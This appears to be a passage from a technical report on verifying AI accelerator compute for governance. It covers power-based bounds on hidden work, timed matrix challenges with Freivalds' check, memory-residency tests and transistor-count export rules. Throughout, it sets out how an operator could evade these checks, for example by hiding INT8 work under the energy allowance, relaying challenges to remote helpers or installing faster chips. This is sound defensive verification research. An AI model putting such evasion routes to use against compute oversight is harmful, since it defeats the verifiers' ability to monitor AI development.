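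Power draw also depends on the data values being processed. About half of a multiplier's input bits flip with each new random number, but none flip if it receives only zeros. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) proposes that these bit flips are why random matrices take more power. The GPU it describes has 3,456 units for 64-bit arithmetic, each with 192 input bits that can flip on every cycle. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a test in which an A100 drew 67% more power with random values than with fixed ones while running about 4% slower, so it used about 74% more energy per operation. The same paper cites another study that found power changes approaching 40%.

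### Two limits on hidden work

When an operator declares a number of FP16 operations, the bound assumes that they ran in FP16. A power meter can't confirm this, so the verifier has to do so by other means. The verifier then needs to know how much extra work the operator could have done without raising the energy reading above what the declared work alone could explain.

An honest operator might have data that are expensive to process and a chip with a high overhead, so the verifier has to accept a reading that high. A dishonest operator whose data are cheap and whose overhead is low uses less than this allowance and can spend the difference on hidden work. This gives the energy limit:

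hidden operations ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) × D + ΔP₀ × T] / r_hid

- D is the number of declared operations and T the length of the observation period in seconds.
- r_hi and r_lo are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation.
- ΔP₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible overhead, in watts.
- r_hid is the lowest energy at which the chip can perform an extra, hidden operation.

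Hidden work also needs machine time. The declared work takes at least D / F_dec seconds, where F_dec is the chip's peak speed in the declared format. The hidden work can use only the time left over, at its own format's peak speed, F_hid:

hidden operations ≤ (T − D / F_dec) × F_hid

To compare chips and periods of different sizes, Kimpson and colleagues divide both limits by F_dec × T, the most operations that the chip could perform in the declared format. Write h for the declared share of that capacity and γ for F_hid / F_dec. The bound on hidden work, β, is then the smaller of two expressions:

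energy limit: s × h + b

time limit: γ × (1 − h)

where s = (r_hi − r_lo) / r_hid and b = ΔP₀ / (r_hid × F_dec).

More declared work gives more cover for hidden energy use but leaves less time for hidden work. The worst case for the verifier is where the two limits are equal:

h = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

β = γ × (s + b) / (s + γ)

For FP16 work on the A100, the energy per declared operation ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A hidden INT8 operation costs at least 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead range is 41.2 watts. The A100's INT8 peak is twice its FP16 peak of 312 trillion operations per second, so γ is 2. These figures give:

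s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

The pico- prefix and the trillions cancel in the second line. The worst case is then a declared share of 42% and a β of 1.16.

Over one hour, the A100 could perform 1.12 × 10^18 FP16 operations, and the declared work is 42% of that, or 4.72 × 10^17. The verifier can't tell whether each of these operations uses 1.10 or 2.19 picojoules, which leaves 514 kilojoules unexplained. The overhead range adds another 148 kilojoules. At 0.51 picojoules each, the total of 662 kilojoules is enough for 1.30 × 10^18 hidden INT8 operations. The declared work needs about 25 minutes at full speed, and the hidden work just fits in the other 35 because INT8 runs twice as fast as FP16.

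An operator can be near this worst case with an ordinary declaration. At the 20% to 60% utilisation that Erben and colleagues found typical of language-model training, the formula gives a β between 0.69 and 1.16.

The bound may overstate the problem, since it assumes that the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work can all occur in the same run. The time limit also uses published peak speeds. With the highest speeds that Kimpson and colleagues measured, 247 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 308 trillion in INT8, β would be 0.91. However, their demonstration showed that the true ambiguity is at least 0.41, so power would remain a weak constraint even if the formula were much too pessimistic.

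Like compute accounting, the formula relies on the chip's reported capacity, and the energy reading doesn't correct a false figure. If the chip were secretly twice as fast as reported, at the same energy per operation, an operator who declared a full hour of FP16 work could finish it in half an hour. The other half hour would be enough for hidden INT8 work equal to twice the reported hourly FP16 capacity, which is still below the energy limit of about 2.4 times that capacity.

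### How the A100 figures were measured

The range for declared work comes from multiplying 2,048-by-2,048 matrices on one A100. Kimpson and colleagues tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, two data locations and six patterns of data values, with 240 measurements of about 1.5 seconds each. They changed the location without changing the arithmetic by either reusing one set of matrices, which could stay in the chip's 40 MB cache, or rotating through eight sets, which were too large to fit. The data patterns ranged from all zeros to a checkerboard in which every bit differed between neighbouring numbers.

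The full span from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules is a factor of 24.8. Multiplying the separately measured factors for the three influences gives 26.5, so treating them as independent is a good approximation. The headline case uses only the FP16 measurements because it assumes the verifier has confirmed the format. When the team repeated the measurements on three more A100s of the same model, the ends of the ranges agreed to within 2% to 3%.

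To estimate the overhead, they measured the chip's power draw in five idle states. It drew as little as 62.9 watts before any program had opened it and as much as 96.2 watts straight after a heavy job. They kept the high reading, even though the chip soon settled, because a meter can't show which idle state a chip is in. They then allowed for a 5% meter error in each direction, which widened the range to 59.8 to 101.0 watts.

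Measuring the energy used by hidden work required a different test design. Each test lasted ten seconds. An FP16 job kept the chip busy for 30% of that time, a varying number of extra multiplications followed, and the chip idled for the rest. The extra matrices contained only zeros, the data that takes the least energy to process. Total energy rose linearly with the number of extra operations, by 0.53 picojoules per operation in INT8 and 0.77 in FP16. The bound uses the lower confidence limits, 0.51 and 0.76.

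The slope matters because the chip draws its overhead power whether or not it does the extra work. Dividing total energy by total operations would attribute part of that overhead to the hidden work and add 0.26 picojoules to the INT8 figure. This would overstate the energy each hidden operation uses, so the verifier's bound would be too tight.

### Checks that lower the bound

Kimpson and colleagues then add checks and assumptions one at a time, each depending on all those before it. The last column converts β into minutes of full-speed FP16 computation per hour:

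| Added condition | What changes | β | Hidden work per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared format confirmed | starting case | 1.16 | 70 minutes |
| Declared work rerun at a known clock speed | cost range falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | 20 minutes |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as tested AI workloads | r_hid rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | 4 minutes |
| Overhead typical of a chip in use | overhead range falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 | 3.5 minutes |

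In a rerun, the verifier repeats the declared work with the original data on trusted hardware and measures its energy, so it has to allow only for differences between its own hardware and the operator's. The 0.05 picojoules is the assumed size of that difference. For accelerators of the same model, the measured spread suggests 0.02 to 0.04 picojoules, which would put β between 0.29 and 0.32. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which Kimpson and colleagues use to represent chips from different makers, β would be 0.54.

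A rerun is of little use if the verifier doesn't know the operator's clock speed, because the chip's voltage is then unknown too. Suppose the work uses 2.19 picojoules per operation on the verifier's machine at a high voltage. At the bottom of the estimated voltage range, the same work would use about 1.46 picojoules per operation on the operator's machine. The difference of 0.73 picojoules is nearly 15 times the assumed hardware gap, and the formula then gives a β of 0.99. Kimpson and colleagues likewise estimate that a verifier without on-site sensing would be limited to a β of about 1.

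The chip could report its clock speed in a form the verifier trusts, the facility could lock the clocks, or an antenna could pick up the clock's electromagnetic emissions. None of these methods is ready for use. The verifier also needs to know where the declared workload stored its data, although on the A100 this made little difference.

The limit on hidden computation falls further if the hidden work is assumed to be useful. Multiplying zeros takes little energy but is useless, so an operator presumably wouldn't bother to hide it. To measure a more realistic workload, the team took a layer from Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, converted it to INT8 and ran it on real text. Two versions used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per additional operation. If hidden work uses at least 2.54 picojoules per operation, the unexplained energy is enough for only about a fifth as many operations.

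Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that two versions of one layer can't establish the minimum energy per operation for all useful computation. If another useful workload used 1.5 picojoules per operation, the bound at this stage would be about 0.12 instead of 0.071.

The final step rules out the lowest overhead readings, because a chip that is computing throughout the observation period can't have overhead as low as that of a chip no program has opened. Overhead still accounts for about 0.040 of the final bound of 0.059. A trusted on-site reading of the overhead could halve the bound to 0.030.

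A verifier might instead assume that the hidden work runs in FP16, because training a frontier model in INT8 is unlikely to succeed. Hidden operations would then use more energy and run no faster than declared ones. This lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier can also rerun the declared work.

Only the rerun reduces the uncertainty by giving the verifier new evidence. The later reductions depend on what the operator is trying to hide and on the chip's state. 0.34 is the more relevant figure for a verifier who can observe the clock but won't make assumptions about the hidden work.

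Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about converting power into operations. They suggest that a verifier could use a chip's power, temperature, cooling and wear to model its energy efficiency for any given workload with small error bars. The two views are compatible, because most of the ambiguity in the A100 results comes from not knowing the workload or the voltage. Where several workloads fit a reading, Baker and colleagues would give the operator a "menu of options", such as a certain number of training operations or a different number of inference operations, and require the operator to provide the results of one of them.

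### Measuring power outside the chip

The A100 figures come from the chip's own energy counter. Kimpson and colleagues trusted it as a laboratory instrument, but a verifier couldn't trust the counter on an operator's chip. The readings may also be inaccurate. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) cites a comparison in which energy readings from older NVIDIA chips were off by up to 73%.

Baker and colleagues note that a few standard external electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre. A meter on each server's power distribution unit gives more detail. To measure each accelerator separately, the verifier may have to change the server's design and insert a device between every chip and its power supply, which could require thousands of devices.

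A meter further from the chip also records the power used by processors, network equipment and cooling, and the power lost in conversion. The verifier has to estimate this extra power and subtract it, and any uncertainty in the estimate widens the overhead range. Suppose a meter covers a server with eight A100s, and the power drawn by the other equipment is known only to within a 400-watt range. That adds 50 watts of uncertainty per accelerator. With a rerun at a known clock speed, this added uncertainty would raise β from 0.34 to 0.64, undoing more than a third of the rerun's gain.

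Purpose-built instruments can measure power closer to the chip. *PowerSensor3* (2025) describes an open-source power meter and reports behaviour in an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada that the GPU's built-in sensors had missed.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the auxiliary power cables of an H200 and recorded the current ten million times per second in five-second traces. A classifier used these traces to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. They point out that an auditor would need physical access to the hardware, protection against tampering and probably a continuous presence on site.

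That set-up can't measure the total energy that the bound requires. The probe responds only to current that varies faster than about 34 times per second, so it misses the steady draw that accounts for much of the energy. Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* and lists two more gaps: the probe doesn't measure voltage, so it records current rather than power, and it misses the current that the GPU draws through its slot on the circuit board. A meter for counting operations would have to cover every supply path and measure both voltage and steady current.

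Current traces are more useful for checking what kind of work an accelerator is doing. Kimpson recorded traces from one H200 doing its declared work, then looked for activity that didn't match them. On a separate test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The tests used a single small model. The verifier also has to witness the reference recordings, because training during them can blind the monitor without triggering an alarm. A mismatch shows that undeclared work ran, but not how much.

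Rack or building power meters might also detect training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the roughly once-a-second cycle in which a large training run alternates between heavy computation and communication. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second, because longer averaging smooths out the cycle. Batteries between the meter and the accelerators could also flatten the cycle. Slow averaging does not affect the bound on hidden operations, which uses only total energy. However, a battery could distort that total by moving energy from one observation period to the next, unless the verifier also checked the battery's charge.

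### How far the A100 result extends

The numbers apply to one GPU model, with one driver version on one cluster. The team couldn't set the clock speed on that cluster, and the chip stayed within 3% of one speed throughout the main test. An operator who controls the clock could probably reach a wider range of energy per operation, which would raise the starting figure of 1.16.

Newer accelerators also support shorter formats such as FP4. If a chip's fastest format ran four times as fast as the declared one and everything else matched the A100, β would be 1.56. It could be higher, because shorter formats usually also use less energy per operation.

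Kimpson and colleagues give no result for several devices. The simplest case is a site of identical accelerators with the same declared format and energy ranges. Adding up both limits across the devices extends the formula to this case, and β would be the same as for one accelerator. The 10,000 accelerators in the earlier example could then hide the work of 11,600 at a β of 1.16, and of 590 at a β of 0.059. Real sites mix chip models and formats, and the operator chooses where to run the declared work. How to calculate a precise bound for such a site is an open question.

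### Several dies, voltages and collective engines

The A100 has a single compute die, so the effects of more complex packages have to be inferred from the model. With two compute dies, the power equation gains a term:

P = r₁ × F₁ + r₂ × F₂ + P₀

A meter on the package's supply measures only the total power the dies draw. If the dies run at the same voltage and clock speed, they can be treated as one larger die. But a maker could put them in separate voltage domains, each with its own supply voltage. An observer could then learn nothing about one die's voltage from the other's clock speed.

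The A100 figures give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose half of the declared work runs on a die with a known clock speed, where the energy per operation is uncertain by 0.05 picojoules, and the other half runs on a die with an unknown clock speed, where it is uncertain by 0.73 picojoules. The average uncertainty is 0.39 picojoules, and β is 0.74, compared with 0.34 when both clock speeds are known. An operator could increase the uncertainty by moving more of the declared work to the unobserved die. A verifier would therefore need the clock speed of every compute die and a record of how the work was divided.

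In a multi-die package, data location would probably have a larger effect than the 4% measured on the A100, because moving data between dies also takes energy. A rerun on an identical package could reproduce most of this traffic, but a rerun on a different accelerator model might not.

Extra dies can also widen the overhead range. If a second compute die doubles both the overhead range and the capacity, b stays the same. A base die like those in the MI300X has no matrix units, so any variation in its power widens the overhead range without adding capacity.

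A collective engine has much the same effect. Its additions are a negligible share of the operation count, but the engine and the network links beside it draw power, and more when they are busy. If this activity added 20 watts to the A100's overhead range, the starting bound would rise only from 1.16 to 1.22, but the tightest bound would rise by more than 40%, from 0.059 to 0.084. A verifier could ignore the engine in a rough estimate but would have to measure its power to rely on a tight bound.

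When a network switch does the summing, much of that energy never passes through the accelerator's supply, so a meter on the accelerator would miss energy that a meter on the whole rack would include. An operator that changes from a ring to in-switch summing can therefore change the energy reading for the same training step, by an amount that depends on where the meter is. The verifier would have to rerun the declared work with the same collective method, or add the difference to the overhead range.

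## Can a timed test prove what an accelerator can do?

A timed test gives direct evidence of an accelerator's speed, whereas the power bound relies on the chip's reported peak speed. In a challenge-response test, the verifier sends the accelerator a problem, times the answer and checks that it is correct. The problem must be fresh and unpredictable, or the operator could work out the answer in advance. It must also be much easier to check than to solve, or the verifier would need about as many accelerators as it is testing.

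### Timing a matrix multiplication

Suppose the verifier wants an H200 to multiply two random 16,384-by-16,384 matrices in FP16. The matrices fill more than a gigabyte, so the verifier sends only a short random number, called a seed, from which both sides generate the same matrices. The multiplication takes

2 × 16,384³ ≈ 8.8 × 10^12 operations

An H200 running at its rated 989 trillion operations per second would finish the multiplication in about 8.9 milliseconds. The network delay can easily be longer. With a 20-millisecond round trip, the answer would arrive after 28.9 milliseconds, so the chip would seem to run at 304 trillion operations per second, less than a third of its rated speed. Sending back the whole 537-megabyte product would add 43 milliseconds on a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

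Chaining many multiplications makes the delay negligible. The operator computes a hash of each product and uses it as the seed for the next pair of matrices, so no multiplication can start before the previous one has finished. Only the last hash has to arrive during the timed period. A chain of 1,000 multiplications takes 8.9 seconds at peak speed, so the 20-millisecond delay changes the result by about 0.2%. Generating the matrices and hashing the products also take time, so the measured speed will still be a little low.

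The operator then sends the full list of hashes, only about 32 kilobytes, and the verifier asks to see some of the products. If the operator had faked a tenth of the products, 30 random picks would include at least one fake 96% of the time.

### Freivalds' check

The verifier still has to check each product it picks. In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published a way to do this that takes little computation. To test whether A × B = C, the verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r.

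For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their product has the rows (2, 3) and (4, 7), but the operator claims that the last number is 8:

| r | A × (B × r) | Claimed C × r | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | no |
| (0, 1) | (3, 7) | (3, 8) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (5, 11) | (5, 12) | yes |

Half of the vectors expose the error. With larger matrices, at least half always do, because switching the entry of r that multiplies a wrong number changes the two sides by different amounts. The two sides can therefore agree for at most one of that entry's two values. After five rounds with independent vectors, the chance that a wrong product passes is at most 1 in 32. After twenty rounds, it is less than one in a million.

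Five rounds of the check on the 16,384-by-16,384 product take about 8 billion operations, roughly 1/1,100 as many as the multiplication itself. The check saves work only when both factors are matrices. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on verifying outsourced language-model computation, points out that checking a matrix times a single vector this way takes as much work as computing it. The paper also gives a stronger version of the check for arithmetic modulo a large prime. Its error rate is at most one divided by the prime, so a single round can be enough.

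The operator must commit to the product by sending its hash before the verifier picks the vector r. Otherwise, the operator could construct a false product that passes the check for that vector.

Rounding is a harder problem because two machines that both do the work in FP16 can get slightly different results if they add the numbers in a different order. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, but if the tolerance is too loose, the operator could do the work in FP8 at twice the speed and get credit for FP16. INT8 avoids this because whole numbers add up exactly, and a sum of 16,384 INT8 products fits easily in a 32-bit total.

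A correct answer also doesn't show which circuits produced it. The A100's general-purpose cores are rated at 19.5 trillion FP32 operations per second, but *Recovering single precision accuracy from Tensor Cores* (2022) reports FP32-accurate multiplication at 51 trillion, using a method that combines three multiplications on the faster FP16 units. An operator could also use Strassen's algorithm to skip some of the multiplications the verifier counts. The test therefore measures the speed a chip would need to finish in the same time using the ordinary method in the stated format, which may be higher than the rate at which the hardware executed operations.

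### Four tests on real GPUs

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tried four kinds of challenge. They wanted to find out whether a GPU was busy, but the same tests give evidence of capacity. They ran two of them on NVIDIA's T4, a small accelerator from 2018, and two on the H100:

| Test | What the GPU has to do | Part it mainly loads | GPU |
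|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | try inputs until one has a hash below a target | general-purpose cores and memory | T4 |
| Sequential squaring | square a large number again and again | general-purpose cores | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | multiply random matrices until a product gives a hash below a target | tensor cores | H100 |
| Memory residency | hash data stored on the GPU earlier | HBM | H100 |

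Only the matrix puzzle loads the tensor cores, which provide nearly all of the capacity in a datasheet figure. Each attempt multiplies two 32,768 by 32,768 matrices, which takes 70 trillion operations, or about 71 milliseconds at the H100's rated FP16 speed. If one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, a solution takes 73 seconds on average. The verifier has to check only the winning product, and did so in these experiments with five rounds of Freivalds' check.

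The drawback of this convenience is that the timings are noisy. Each attempt succeeds or fails by chance, so a slow machine can sometimes beat a fast one. Monfared and colleagues give a formula for drawing a conclusion from many solutions. If a machine finds 20 solutions, the formula shows with 95% confidence only that it has at least about 66% of the speed its average time suggests. With 400 solutions the figure rises to 92%, but at 73 seconds each these would take about eight hours. Easier puzzles would produce solutions faster, but there would be more products to check.

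The pass rule is also lenient. With 20 solutions and a 5% risk of failing an honest machine, it allows 39% more time than the average, so a machine at 72% of the required speed would pass about half the time. To prove a minimum speed, a verifier should use the lower confidence limit instead. A fixed chain of multiplications has none of this randomness, so it seems the better test of capacity.

In sequential squaring, the GPU repeatedly squares a number modulo a product of two secret primes, and each step needs the result of the one before. Monfared and colleagues ran 256 such chains at once, and their run times varied far less than those of the hash puzzle. A short proof lets the verifier confirm the result without repeating the squarings. The test shows that the general-purpose cores were working but reveals very little about matrix speed.

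Other work on the GPU slowed all the tests. On the T4, a language model that occupied 2 GB of memory delayed the hash puzzle moderately, and one that occupied 9 GB delayed it more. The matrix puzzle on the H100 also took longer alongside larger models. A late answer could therefore mean a slow chip or a busy one, so a capacity test needs an otherwise idle accelerator. Running the computing puzzles continuously also draws extra power and slows down the operator's legitimate work.

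*Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) describes a method that might reduce that overhead. It turns matrix multiplications that the operator already wanted to do into proof of work, with little extra computation. However, Kimpson and colleagues observe that such schemes give only a lower bound on declared work.

Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators. They don't claim that the measurements fully resist a determined operator or cryptographically prove that the work ran correctly. They set no formal thresholds for the experiments and didn't quantify how often an honest operator would fail the tests or a dishonest one would pass. The contention experiments also used ordinary workloads, whereas a cheating operator would schedule its hidden work around the test.

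### Memory-residency tests

In a memory-residency test, the verifier first fills part of the accelerator's HBM with random data, which can't be compressed. At an unpredictable moment it sends a fresh number, and the accelerator has to mix this number with the stored data and return a hash. Each memory access depends on the result of the previous one, so the accelerator can't fetch the data early. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, it has to come back over a slower link. The extra delay is roughly

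delay ≈ data size ÷ link bandwidth

In 550 measurements with 60 GB of data on an H100, answers took more than 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory than when it was in HBM. This difference was easy to see, but it doesn't closely confirm the formula, because a 64 GB/s link would need about 940 milliseconds to carry all 60 GB once. When the GPU also ran a model with 72 billion parameters, the model and the test data didn't both fit in HBM, so some of the test data spilled into host memory and the answers came visibly later.

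The signal shrinks as links get faster. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) lists the H100's HBM bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. For 16 GB of data, the read times would be:

| Where the data is | Bandwidth | Read time | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accelerator's HBM | 3,350 GB/s | 5 ms | none |
| Host memory, coherent link | 450 GB/s | 36 ms | 31 ms |
| Host memory, ordinary link | 64 GB/s | 250 ms | 245 ms |

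A verifier on another continent could miss a 31-millisecond delay amid normal variation in network delay, but a verifier with a timer in the same rack would detect it. Using more test data would also help, because 60 GB over the coherent link would add about 115 milliseconds. Inside a Blackwell package, the test can't show which die's memory holds the data, because each die can read the other's memory about as fast as its own.

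Each accelerator also needs different test data, because otherwise several could share one copy. At 60 GB each, 10,000 accelerators would need 600 TB, which takes about 13 hours to deliver over a 100-gigabit link.

Passing a timed memory test shows that the accelerator has at least the declared amount of fast memory and isn't using it for anything else. The test doesn't measure arithmetic speed. It also can't rule out extra memory, because an operator with twice the declared amount could keep the test data in one half and a model in the other.

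### Earlier work on timing GPUs

Researchers had used timing to check GPUs before, though for a different purpose. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to check that an A100 is running unaltered code. The test program computes a checksum of its own instructions, starting from an unpredictable number, while keeping the chip as busy as possible. An operator who tampers with the program either gets the wrong checksum or needs extra time.

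The fastest version of the program took 0.4941 seconds on average and reached 99% of the peak rate at which the chip can issue instructions. Times above 0.4964 seconds counted as suspicious. Adding a single do-nothing instruction to the program's loop raised the time to at least 0.4966 seconds, so the test could detect it.

To get this precision, the team had to write machine code by hand, which ran about 230% faster than the same program put through NVIDIA's assembler. A capacity test that used ordinary compiled code could therefore miss much of a chip's speed. Blocking one kind of tampering also requires code that rewrites itself as it runs, and the practical version with this protection reached only 75% of peak.

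SAGE can't establish capacity, because the verifier must already know the GPU's model, number of cores and clock speed. Its checksum also uses integer instructions and leaves the tensor cores idle. Checking the answer took 102 seconds on one processor and 22 on another, many times longer than the test itself, whereas Freivalds' check takes a small fraction of the work needed to compute the answer. SAGE does provide evidence that a well-written test can leave a chip of known speed almost no room for other work.

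### Stopping one device from answering for another

A timed answer shows that some machine did the work quickly, but not which one. If the verifier tested the 10,000 accelerators one after another with the 8.9-second chain, a single H200 could answer for all of them in about 25 hours. The verifier therefore has to test them all at once. If all 10,000 chains finish in 8.9 seconds, the machines that took part have a combined speed of at least 9.9 × 10^18 operations per second, however the operator divided the work.

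The same applies inside a package. A test that runs on one of the MI300X's eight compute dies can show at most 163 of the package's 1,307 trillion FP16 operations per second. If the verifier tested the dies in turn, one working die could produce all eight results. A die might also run faster alone than when sharing the package's power and cooling with the other seven, so adding the separate results could overstate the total. The verifier should send enough work to load every die at once and judge the package by its total speed. That total should not depend on whether the operator has partitioned the package into several logical devices.

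Simultaneous testing doesn't stop machines outside the site from helping. A matrix chain is easy to send elsewhere because the site only has to send out a seed and receive a hash. Monfared and colleagues expect the matrix puzzle to be hard to pass to ordinary processors or small GPUs. They also propose a fingerprint based on rounding errors, which differ between GPU models, but an identical GPU elsewhere would produce the same fingerprint. They accept this substitution in their threat model, but a verifier can't accept it when counting the accelerators at a site.

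Ivanov and colleagues place their verifier on the same machine as the GPU and rely on network delay to expose a distant helper. This fails if the helper's chip is fast enough to make up for the delay. In a half-second test, a GPU 10% faster would save 45 milliseconds, enough for a round trip to a site in another country. Short rounds prevent this if a device at the site sends each new seed only after receiving the previous hash, because the helper then incurs the delay again with every 8.9-millisecond multiplication. A helper with a round-trip delay of 10 milliseconds would be late however fast its chip was.

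A remote verifier needs long chains to make the network delay unimportant, but this means it can't easily detect outside help. A verifier with a timer on site can use short rounds, which would reveal the delay from contacting a distant helper. A helper in the next building would still be fast enough to avoid detection, so inspectors would also have to disconnect the site's outside links during the test.

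Recognising individual chips would also help. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measure how long each block of a GPU's cores takes to reach different regions of memory. They report that the resulting map is a stable fingerprint of the physical chip. They designed the method for customers who rent GPUs and want to know whether they get the same machine each time. An operator that controls the driver might be able to falsify the measurements.

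### Measured speed and rated speed

Even an honest operator with an idle chip may not reach the rated speed. The fastest A100 runs that Kimpson and colleagues measured compare with the published peaks as follows, in trillions of operations per second:

| Format | Rated | Measured | Measured share | TPP from measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 312 | 246.9 | 79% | 3,950 |
| INT8 | 624 | 307.7 | 49% | 2,462 |

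The A100's rated speeds give it a TPP of 4,992, above the 4,800 threshold in the US export rules. A laboratory that relied on these timings alone would put the chip below the threshold.

The clock probably explains little of the shortfall. NVIDIA bases its peak figures on the chip's boost clock of 1,410 MHz, and the clock in the team's main A100 experiment never fell below 1,335 MHz. Software and matrix size are more likely causes. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) found that accelerators rarely reach their listed peaks, especially with small matrices. *Dissecting the NVidia Turing T4 GPU via Microbenchmarking* (2019) also reported a shortfall with short formats on the T4, where INT8 and INT4 programs built with one of NVIDIA's own code libraries stayed below 50% of the theoretical speed.

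A verifier who required the rated speed would fail honest operators. A fairer threshold would be the speed of the same program on a trusted accelerator of the same model. With that threshold, the test is useful against an operator who overstates capacity.

The test can't rule out that the chip is faster than the measured speed. Suppose an operator declares A100s but has installed H200s. Each H200 could run the test at the A100's measured pace of 247 trillion operations per second, which is a quarter of the H200's rated speed, and have up to three quarters of its capacity left for hidden work. The verifier would see no slowdown, because the operator could give the test priority and hold it to a steady pace. The rounding fingerprint might expose the swap, since the H200 is a different model.

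A timed test would probably not expose a faster version of the same model. *LEONARDO* (2023), which describes the European supercomputer of that name, lists a custom A100 with 124 active blocks instead of the standard 108. Its rated speed is 358 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 716 trillion in INT8, about 15% above the standard A100's. It would pass any speed test designed for the standard version, and the verifier would have no reason to suspect the difference.

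## Can physical inspection set a ceiling on capacity?

A timed test can't expose understated capacity because the operator controls how fast the chip runs during the test. But the operator can't add silicon to a finished package or remove any, so a verifier could estimate the chip's maximum capacity from the amount of silicon, without switching it on.

### What an idle package reveals

The most useful measurement is the total area of the compute dies. Each manufacturing process has a maximum density of transistors, the switches that make up a chip's circuits. Multiplying the area by that density gives the most transistors the package can contain. An inspector can measure the area with simple tools once the cooler and any lid are off. Identifying the process is harder, because it requires either the factory's records or a sample for a laboratory to cut open and examine under an electron microscope.

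A verifier can set a ceiling on memory bandwidth by counting the stacks of HBM, but only if they also know the memory's generation. Blackwell's eight stacks supply 8 terabytes per second, or 1 each, while the 12 stacks in AMD's MI455X supply 23.3, or about 1.9 each. A package with six stacks could therefore supply nearly 12 terabytes per second or only 6, which is just below the limit in the January 2026 export rule. The verifier could infer little about arithmetic performance from either figure.

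Power delivery limits arithmetic more directly, because the contacts under the package and the regulators on the board can carry only so much current. Kimpson and colleagues attributed as little as 0.76 picojoules to an extra FP16 operation on the A100. At that rate, a board that can supply 1 kilowatt could support at most about 1,320 trillion FP16 operations per second. Chips made on a newer process need less energy per operation, so the verifier would have to measure a trusted chip made on the same process, and even then power would be only a loose guide to computation.

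### The US foundry rule

The US government already uses a physical estimate of this kind in its rule of January 2025, which makes factories and packaging companies presume that an advanced logic chip falls under part a of entry 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the estimate in two steps:

transistors per die = density of the process × die area

transistors per package = sum over all its advanced logic dies

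"Advanced" means made on a process of 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. The estimate tends to be too high, so if it is close to the limit, the factory may instead use standard design software to count the transistors in the chip's design file.

The bureau chose this measure because a factory can check it: the factory knows its own process and the size of the die. It may be unable to check a chip's speed, because the designer can lie about it, contracts may forbid the factory to analyse the design, and speed can be hard to work out even from the design file.

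Adding up the transistors on all of a product's dies closes a loophole in the bureau's earlier guidance, which treated a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as suspicious. A customer could order dies just below that number and have another company combine them. The MI300X has 153 billion transistors spread over 12 dies, an average of about 13 billion per die.

Without a statement from an approved or authorised designer, a factory that packaged the chip itself can overcome the presumption by attesting that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The factory must have done the packaging outside Macau and the countries under US arms embargo, which include China. If another company packaged the chip, that company must be approved and must make the attestation.

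For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no higher figure for 2028, which looks like an oversight.

The rule is still in force, though the government has changed it twice in 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date after which designers keep authorised status only if they have applied for approval from 13 April to 31 December. A larger change took effect on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), transistor attestations no longer suffice for designers located in, or owned from, the more restricted country groups or five newly controlled countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). Those designers generally need approved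 or authorised status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that companies headquartered in some friendly countries, including Israel, can't become authorised and so need full approval.

The transistor count therefore now matters mainly for designers whom the US government has less reason to suspect. That seems sensible, because having fewer than 30 billion transistors does not prove that a chip has low capacity. If a process can fit 140 million transistors into each square millimetre, a die just under the limit would cover about 214 mm². With the H100's capacity per unit of area, it would have a TPP of about 4,170, which is below 4,800. But it would also have the H100's performance density of 19.4, so it would still fall under part a. Four such chips together would have slightly more capacity than one H100.

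### A ceiling from the H100's ratio

To turn a transistor count into a speed, a verifier needs to know how much arithmetic a transistor can support. One option is to take the ratio from a known chip. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a peak of 989 trillion dense FP16 operations per second, or about 12.4 trillion per billion transistors. Applying that ratio to other packages gives these ceilings, in trillions of FP16 operations per second:

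| Package | Transistors | Ceiling | Rated peak | Ceiling exceeds rating by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B200) | 208 billion | 2,570 | 2,250 | 14% |
| MI300X | 153 billion | 1,890 | 1,307 | 45% |

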